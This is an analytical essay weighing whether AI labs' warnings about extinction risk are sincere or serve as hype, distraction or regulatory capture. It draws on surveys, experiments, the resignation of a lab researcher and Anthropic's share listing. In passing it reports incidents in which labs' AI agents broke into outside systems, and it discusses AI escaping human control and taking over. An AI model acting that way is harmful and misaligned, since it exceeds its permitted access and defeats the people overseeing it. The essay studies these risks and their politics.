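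In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2026) says the warnings are bad salesmanship. He imagines a company whose microwave cooks perfectly but paralyses everyone in the house, and whose salesman admits that it may do worse. The blogger Scott Alexander also rejects the advertising argument. Serazio's own research gives them some support. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for people starting businesses. When AI companies pay to reach customers, they seem to prefer reassurance. Serazio thinks this is because AI is unpopular, so advertisers have to make it feel like a natural part of people's lives. If he is right, fear is less likely to win customers, though it may still win investors, who can profit from a product without liking it.

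Anyone who argues that risk warnings are advertising must also explain what the danger adds, because a lab can call its models powerful without calling them dangerous. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* promised enormous progress in medicine, and Altman compared GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. Warnings may attract attention. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and got far more coverage than a small research release would normally receive. Warnings may also make a lab more credible, since people tend to trust a seller who admits a fault. Marketing researchers call this two-sided advertising, but the faults that advertisers admit are usually minor, unlike a risk of human extinction.

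There is another reason why warning about extinction might do little harm to a company's share price. Suppose a warning persuades an investor that a lab's chance of a huge payoff, if humanity survives, is 12% instead of 10%, but also that there is a 10% chance of everyone dying first. The chance of collecting is then 0.9 × 12%, or 10.8%, which is still above the original 10%. An investor choosing between shares could even ignore the extinction risk, because if everyone dies no other investment will pay out either. By contrast, if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its maker may have to pay damages while its rivals do not. A lab that cared only about its share price would therefore speak more freely about extinction than about lawsuits. It would still have to be careful, since governments might take the warning seriously and regulate the labs, which alone would bear the cost.

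A researcher could test the claim by showing two groups of investors the same pitch, adding a risk warning for one group, and comparing their offers. A third group could see an equally bold pitch that doesn't mention danger, since boldness alone might raise offers. Stock market reactions to real warnings are harder to interpret because labs often publish warnings together with new products.

### Changing the subject

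*Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that talk of an AI doomsday drew attention away from the risks AI poses today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Lennard (2026) repeats the charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich.

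As an argument about the companies' interests, it has four premises:

1. Officials, journalists and voters have only limited attention for AI.
2. Warnings about a future catastrophe take up some of it.
3. Without the warnings, more of that attention would go to present harms such as discrimination, deepfakes and pollution.
4. Rules against present harms would cost the labs more than rules against future ones.

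The fullest case for this argument comes from *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* by Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decision-making. It begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research on whether smoking was harmful. Other industries copied them. Meta and YouTube did so in court in 2026, when their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to show that their products were addictive. AI companies, on this account, do something new by pointing to a much greater future harm instead of disputing the evidence of present harm.

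Kayser-Bril cites American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 that discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act, according to Kayser-Bril. He doubts that the executives planned this in secret. He thinks they probably saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

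The order of events fits the argument, but it also fits other explanations. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and officials may have begun to write about new risks because the technology had changed. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some present uses of AI and sets duties for systems that affect people's jobs, schooling or access to credit. France, Germany and Italy tried to soften its rules for large models in late 2023, mainly because they feared that strict rules would hold back European companies, and they would have done so without any talk of extinction.

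AlgorithmWatch's formal position is milder than Kayser-Bril's article. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation also takes long-term risks seriously, and they object to extreme positions at both ends. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of extinction attract users and strengthen the industry they are supposed to restrain. It also thinks they feed the idea of an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. In a November 2026 article listed on its website, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and points to established methods of risk assessment.

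Not all executives benefit from changing the subject in this way, and a company can benefit from arguing that doomsday talk suits the industry. Nick Clegg made the distraction argument when he was Meta's president of global affairs, saying that speculation about the future shouldn't crowd out present problems. Meta was then giving away models that anyone could download and modify, and strict rules about catastrophic misuse would have hurt that strategy more than OpenAI's.

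### The distraction experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment, and the researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to fit the data.

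In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. They took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style between newspapers wouldn't affect the answers.

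Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should give lower ratings to immediate harms than the control group did. The table shows the changes that the extinction headlines produced:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
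|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
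| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 chance alone would make three or four of them look true.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed the significance threshold after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and the effect did not reappear. Based on the new estimate and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true change probably lies between about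 −0.2 and +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the earlier one but not a small fall. People in all groups of the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, and the third experiment found a smaller rise that wasn't statistically significant after the adjustment. This fits the idea that people who hear about doomsday conclude that AI is powerful in general. But the ability to cause harm isn't the same as usefulness, and the participants weren't deciding whether to buy anything.

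The experiments measure what individuals think just after reading five headlines. Years of such headlines might have a larger effect, and a warning from a chief executive might work differently from a newspaper story. A larger difficulty is that participants can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while institutions often have to choose between them. A committee with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing, and a foundation can't give the same money to two research centres. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view, that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Kayser-Bril's argument is about those institutions, so it is compatible with every result in the table.

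### Agendas and budgets

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs, sets out their premises and tests each one. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper isn't neutral either. In its reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms in four ways. It increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their bills on the future too.

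Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment and warnings rose together, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused this growth, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both. That explanation is good for 2023 but weaker for a company such as Anthropic, which has made the dangers of AI part of its identity from the beginning and has raised very large sums, though that doesn't show that the warnings helped.

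Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the warnings gave executives their influence. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. Kayser-Bril uses the tobacco companies to show how unusual the AI labs are, while Swoboda and colleagues use them to show that companies don't need frightening stories to get their way. Both can be right, but the comparison raises a question about Kayser-Bril's argument. If warning the public about your own product were such a good defence, some earlier industry would probably have tried it, and he notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

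Their evidence on how companies steer the discussion is thinner. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline, and that OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's contracts stopped staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. They infer that OpenAI tries to restrict talk of all harms rather than using future ones as a distraction. But a company could easily talk about extinction in public while keeping its staff quiet about particular faults, which is what one would expect if talk of extinction costs its shareholders less.

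Swoboda and colleagues' examples from politics are stronger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also point to internet searches and to funding for AI ethics organisations, which held steady or grew while people talked more about extinction. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased text out of training data may do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control.

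Attention to present harms has risen, but that doesn't show whether the warnings crowded them out, because ChatGPT made people pay more attention to everything about AI. If total attention tripled and the share that went to present harms fell by half, attention to present harms would still have grown by 50%. A researcher would have to compare shares, which could be done by counting hearings, bills, grants and newspaper articles on each kind of harm before and after a prominent warning, preferably in countries where the warnings received different amounts of coverage. The researcher would also need to know whether the new bills on catastrophic risk replaced other bills or added to them. The evidence so far makes it unlikely that doomsday talk has driven present harms off the agenda, but it is little help in judging whether such talk has slowed work on them.

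### Keeping competitors out

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, accused Anthropic that October of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Fortune (2025) also took up his phrase "doomer industrial complex". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has made a similar charge, which also comes from the left. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who has long criticised the large AI companies, told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies' warnings are "a ploy for regulatory capture" and that existing laws could already hold them liable.

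On this account, warnings make legislators more willing to regulate AI, the new rules cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, and the large ones gain more from weaker competition than they spend on compliance. The costs of testing, audits and lawyers are largely fixed. If they came to $50 million a year, they would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but two and a half times the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million a year.

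Sacks thinks the warnings bring about regulation that favours the large labs. He could be right even if the warnings attracted no extra investment. Investors could dislike them and customers could ignore them, and the labs would still gain if legislators responded with a licence that only large companies could afford. His claim fits less well with Kayser-Bril's view that the warnings are a distraction that protects the labs from regulation. Both can be true only if the labs get strict rules for future models, which burden their rivals, and light rules for the products they sell now.

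Whether regulation would protect large AI labs from competitors depends on the details of the rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models, but he added that the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source work below some threshold. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* treats such testimony as partly a sales tactic. California's bill on catastrophic risks, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A typical start-up would have been exempt, and Newsom complained that the bill ignored the dangers of smaller models. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is hard to explain if they expected it to shut out competitors, since they were among the companies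 best placed to profit from a barrier to entry.

Rules with such a threshold would also add little to the existing barrier, because a company that can spend billions of dollars on chips and data centres can afford another $50 million for testing. Competitors that publish their models for anyone to download have the most to fear, because they can't withdraw a released model or control what people do with it. A law that made developers responsible for later misuse would hurt them more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their best models on their own servers. It would also hurt the many start-ups that build on downloaded models. Sacks's charge would therefore be most convincing if a lab that keeps its models closed lobbied for that kind of liability, or for a licence without an exemption for small companies. Gebru thinks existing law already covers much of the harm, so her version needs different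 evidence. It would gain support if labs that campaign for rules on future catastrophes also lobbied against liability for the products they sell today.

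## The argument that the warnings are sincere, or too mild

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes all the critics' accounts of what the labs gain from their warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he calls the three accusations (hype, distraction and regulatory capture) "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big AI companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

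Some of the labs' staff say that executives are more frightened than they admit in public, which would make the warnings too mild.

### Experts outside the companies

Alexander starts with a 2024 survey by Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. According to Alexander, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

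*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous survey round, from October 2023. The researchers looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and reached 18,459 people. The invitation offered a reward and mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Nearly all of them answered a general question about how advanced AI would turn out for humanity and one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

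| What the question asked about | Answers | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

In 2023, then, only one of the four wordings would have supported "over half". That wording was narrower than the one above it, so its share should not have been higher, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the others. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can hold all these views and still count towards Alexander's total.

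Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today. He may be right, but the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, the year the labs' leaders signed the statement on extinction.

People who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that 10% of those who didn't reply chose not to because of their opinions. AI Impacts doubts the share was that high and thinks the effect would be small anyway. But 10% would be about 1,570 people, and if they had all replied and put the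 risk below 10%, the 47% in the table would fall to about 30%.

AI Impacts has a better answer to the charge that activists produced the result, which is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. Committed worriers are therefore unlikely to explain the median, but part of the expert agreement comes from people who had hardly considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety concepts. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates.

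The survey is also less independent of the companies than Alexander's argument suggests. It was funded by Open Philanthropy, whose money comes largely from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men worry about AI risk and invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Most of the money raised for the survey went to the respondents, and there is no sign that the funders influenced the answers, though funders can affect which questions researchers ask.

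The claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" can be tested by comparing industry with academia, and AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, found a more mixed result. Twenty of them, from labs and universities, named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The labs' most alarming recent warnings are about that scenario.

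Other outsiders give much lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which forecasters with strong track records gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The question left out disempowerment and outcomes after 2100, which explains some of the difference from the higher estimates.

Alexander also discusses the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began campaigning that year. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander points out that he runs a $3 billion AI company.

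Agreement from outsiders matters because it doesn't depend on the labs' motives. Suppose a lab would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time if the danger were real and 70% of the time if it weren't, because warnings help it in other ways. Someone who put the danger at 10% should raise that estimate only to 12.5% after hearing the lab. If an unaffiliated expert would give the warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, hearing the expert instead should raise the estimate from 10% to about 36%. A second expert who has read the same papers adds less evidence than the first. The evidence from outsiders is strong enough that the labs' finances aren't a reason to dismiss the danger, though it doesn't support any precise probability.

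### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second reason concerns the executives themselves, mainly Dario Amodei. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI and it was still a charity with no shares to sell, he said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate.

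Other leaders have been consistent too. Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. But Mark Zuckerberg called such doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and Meta's executives have mostly played them down since.

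Amodei's belief predates the share sale by thirteen years, which is strong evidence that he, at least, means what he says. But an honest speaker still chooses what to stress, when to speak and how to phrase it, and we can learn little about those choices from his early belief.

Experts worry about many AI risks, so labs have to choose which to stress. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three domains of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The top choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). A lab executive who sincerely worried about all of these could still speak mostly about whichever was least awkward for the company. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks something like this is happening. She complained to the Associated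 Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers such as military AI, which already kills people (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

The timing of the warnings is harder to judge. The two companies' loudest warnings came in September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing and the American midterm elections. They also followed a series of incidents in which the labs' AI agents had broken into outside systems, so an executive with no shares might have spoken up then too. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), Judd Legum quotes Musk saying that month that the danger was "very significant at this point". SpaceX had already raised its money in June, so its listing can't explain Musk's timing, though he was talking about his competitors' models.

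Anthropic's prospectus attributes the concern about existential risk to unnamed people inside and outside the company and hedges it with conditions, while Amodei's essays are much more direct.

Investors can also select founders who sincerely fear advanced AI, just as they select founders who sincerely expect it soon. Tallinn, who had funded research on extinction risk for years, led Anthropic's first funding round and was presumably as sincere as Amodei. Amodei's fears helped attract the investors in that round. Other investors have funded people who don't share those fears, including LeCun, so founders don't have to issue warnings to raise money.

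One of Alexander's own stories shows how much commercial pressure can limit the influence of sincere people. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented a plan for a coalition of labs that would avoid a dangerous race. He later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept coming back to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander tells this story to show that Amodei really cared about safety, but he also writes that Brockman's side usually won.

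### Whether a plot would make sense

The third reason is that scaring people would be a stupid way to get rich, and events in the autumn of 2026 give this some support. David Sacks said Anthropic's share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). President Trump, whose government could help or hinder the labs, dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". A company that cared only about its listing would be unlikely to provoke either man a few weeks beforehand.

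This is a good argument against the idea of a secret plan, but few of the critics believe there is one. A warning can begin in real fear and later become useful to the company. The Associated Press reported that the companies treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders, just when they needed new capital. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

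Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, agrees with Serazio that even sincere warnings can help sell a company (凤凰网, *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？*, 2026). Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents looked less like polished publicity than a sign that companies don't fully understand what their models do.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects his posts and his colleagues' replies. Coxon told CNN that he was afraid of AI that makes itself more intelligent, not of what the models can do now.

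Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, about ten weeks before they began trading, which makes his warning much harder to fake than an executive's interview. The sacrifice also suggests that someone with inside knowledge thought the danger was serious, but it doesn't show that he was right, since people sometimes give up large sums for mistaken beliefs.

Many of his colleagues agreed with him and kept their jobs. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Anna Wang, who moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, said Coxon's fears were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know the odds of literal extinction, but that humanity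 would be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current "frankly terrifying pace".

Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic went public. The offer cannot be tested, because no one can improve the odds of survival by destroying shares. Hubinger's reply is more informative. A general statement that AI is dangerous may make Anthropic look powerful, but an admission by its head of alignment research that the company has no plan is bad publicity for a lab that sells itself as the careful one.

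Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If this is true, commercial pressure is making their public warnings milder, whereas critics say it leads to exaggeration. His colleagues confirmed in their replies that many researchers are afraid, but said little about whether executives tone down their fears. Hinton's case offers some support, since he said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Google had apparently not asked him to keep quiet, but he expected his job to restrain him anyway.

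Public estimates partly fit this idea. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who called his own estimate "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote the essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The other estimates come from Alexander and Zeteo.

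| Person | Link to the labs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Works at Google DeepMind | At least 10% that AI leads to extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills everyone within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10% to 50% in 2023; called 10% reasonable in 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | About 50% that "doom" follows soon after human-level AI |
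| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% that everyone dies |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% that AI kills everyone |

Most of the people who have left the labs give higher figures than current staff, the opposite of what one would expect if labs inflated the danger to sell their products. The most frightened people may be the most likely to leave, or those who stay may hold back. The figures also refer to different events and periods, and journalists are more likely to quote people with dramatic numbers. The lab staff look slightly more worried than the researchers in the 2023 survey, whose medians were 5% or 10%.

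Researchers at Google, such as Nanda, have less need to impress outside investors than those at Anthropic, such as Hubinger, yet Nanda's estimate is much like Hubinger's. Christiano seems to think the danger has moved closer. He now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

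### Warning the public and courting investors

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of telling different audiences different things. On the day Anthropic listed, he wrote that its leaders warn the public that recursive self-improvement could create uncontrollable systems and cause human extinction within a decade. He said they are also racing towards it and boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Sacks, who wants faster development rather than a pause, also says Anthropic is racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone.

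The two messages don't contradict each other. A system that improves itself could be both extremely valuable to its owner and extremely dangerous to everyone else, and Anthropic's leaders may believe both. Tegmark's charge is about emphasis and conduct, so it would hold even if every executive at Anthropic were sincere. An investor who hears mainly about the advantage and a voter who hears mainly about the danger will want different things from the company, which can get money from the investor and trust from the voter. Tegmark isn't a neutral judge, since his institute campaigns against racing to build such systems.

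In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators get the same access to the labs' models as employees do, and that the companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. A few days later, Legum called the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. That accusation about conduct is easier to check than one about motives. A lab gives up less under limits that bind everyone than by slowing down alone, since it keeps its position relative to its rivals. Shared limits may also do more good, because a lab that stops by itself leaves its rivals free to continue.

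### The case for a careful lab

The labs answer Tegmark with the reasoning Seymour described, that careless people will build the technology if careful people don't. At Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

In the post "Against SURA", Alexander accepts a version of the argument. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and Coxon did roughly this by leaving the lab and telling the media and governments why. Alexander wants to keep open another possibility, in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make their systems safe, and release them only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

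Whether a careful lab makes the world safer by joining the race depends on how much it speeds the race up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if an ordinary lab builds superintelligence first and 10% if the careful one does, and that the careful lab has a one in three chance of getting there first. The overall risk is then about 16.7%, compared with 20% without the careful lab. But if its presence makes everyone hurry enough to add more than 3.3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the world would have been safer without it. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a lab's leaders would struggle to estimate them impartially because their jobs and shares depend on the answer.

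Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is functionally the same as that of people who openly want to dominate the technology. He thinks both amount to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it quickly. He finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful in tone, but rivals may not be able to see that difference, and if they can't, they will speed up in response to either.

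Hubinger's admission is a problem for the plan too, because a lead is only useful if the lab knows what to do with it. More time could help find a method, but that is also an argument for slowing everyone down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make researchers most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

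An executive whose warnings are sincere can still be under pressure to raise money. Anyone who believes the careful-lab argument has to keep their lab at the frontier, which takes tens of billions of dollars a year. Such an executive needs investors' money even without caring about personal wealth, and may feel more pressure to please investors than a cynic, who could sell the company and retire.

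## Whether investors pay more for a dangerous product

If risk warnings work as advertising, investors should pay more for a lab after hearing them, but if Alexander is right that scaring people is a poor way to get rich, they should pay the same or less. The result would show whether labs have a financial reason to issue warnings, though not whether the warnings are sincere.

### What investors and analysts said

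Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported how several analysts and investors viewed the warnings. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and said the end of civilisation didn't come up in S&P's meetings. But rating agencies judge whether a company will repay its debts, and lenders earn the same interest whether AI proves enormously profitable or merely useful. Lenders therefore have little to gain from a technology that sounds powerful, so Sarma's answer may not hold for shareholders.

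Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the danger could help the labs. If AI is a serious threat, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves, so optional spending becomes necessary. Singh also said the attention was what a company wants during a roadshow, the series of meetings where it pitches its shares before a listing.

Singh's reasoning fits some dangers better than others. A hospital that fears AI-assisted hackers may well pay for an AI system that finds the holes in its software first. But if an AI system escapes human control, nobody can protect themselves by buying more AI from the lab that built it. The extra spending would also go to every lab that sells a defence, so a warning from Anthropic might help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Singh's account therefore explains why people who own AI shares might welcome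 talk of danger, but on that account a single lab has only a weak reason to start it.

The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that investors were "all over the map". Some feared that doom talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their holdings. If the government took 10% without paying, existing shares would lose a tenth of their value. A warning that made this five percentage points more likely would therefore cause an expected loss of 0.5%, or about $7.5 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

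Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the broker Siebert, worried far more about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed millions of computers in 2024 and wiped out much of the company's market value. This fits the earlier point that a shareholder can ignore the risk of extinction but not a failure that hurts one company.

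### The listing as a test

Ten weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). It sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion, as Anthropic reported. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

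The warnings didn't put buyers off. Someone who thinks the warnings are advertising could go further and point out that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion in November, after its staff had talked publicly about extinction.

The first-day gain doesn't support that argument. Investors had known about the warnings for ten weeks, so the offer price already reflected their view of the warnings. The gain shows how far the banks had set the price below what buyers would pay, and banks usually set it somewhat low.

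The rise since May is more relevant, but it has other explanations. About $118 billion of the November valuation was cash that Anthropic raised in the listing and the sale to its suppliers. Without that money the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, roughly 40% more than in May. Its revenue grew much faster, from $16.2 billion in the first half of the year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) to $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone.

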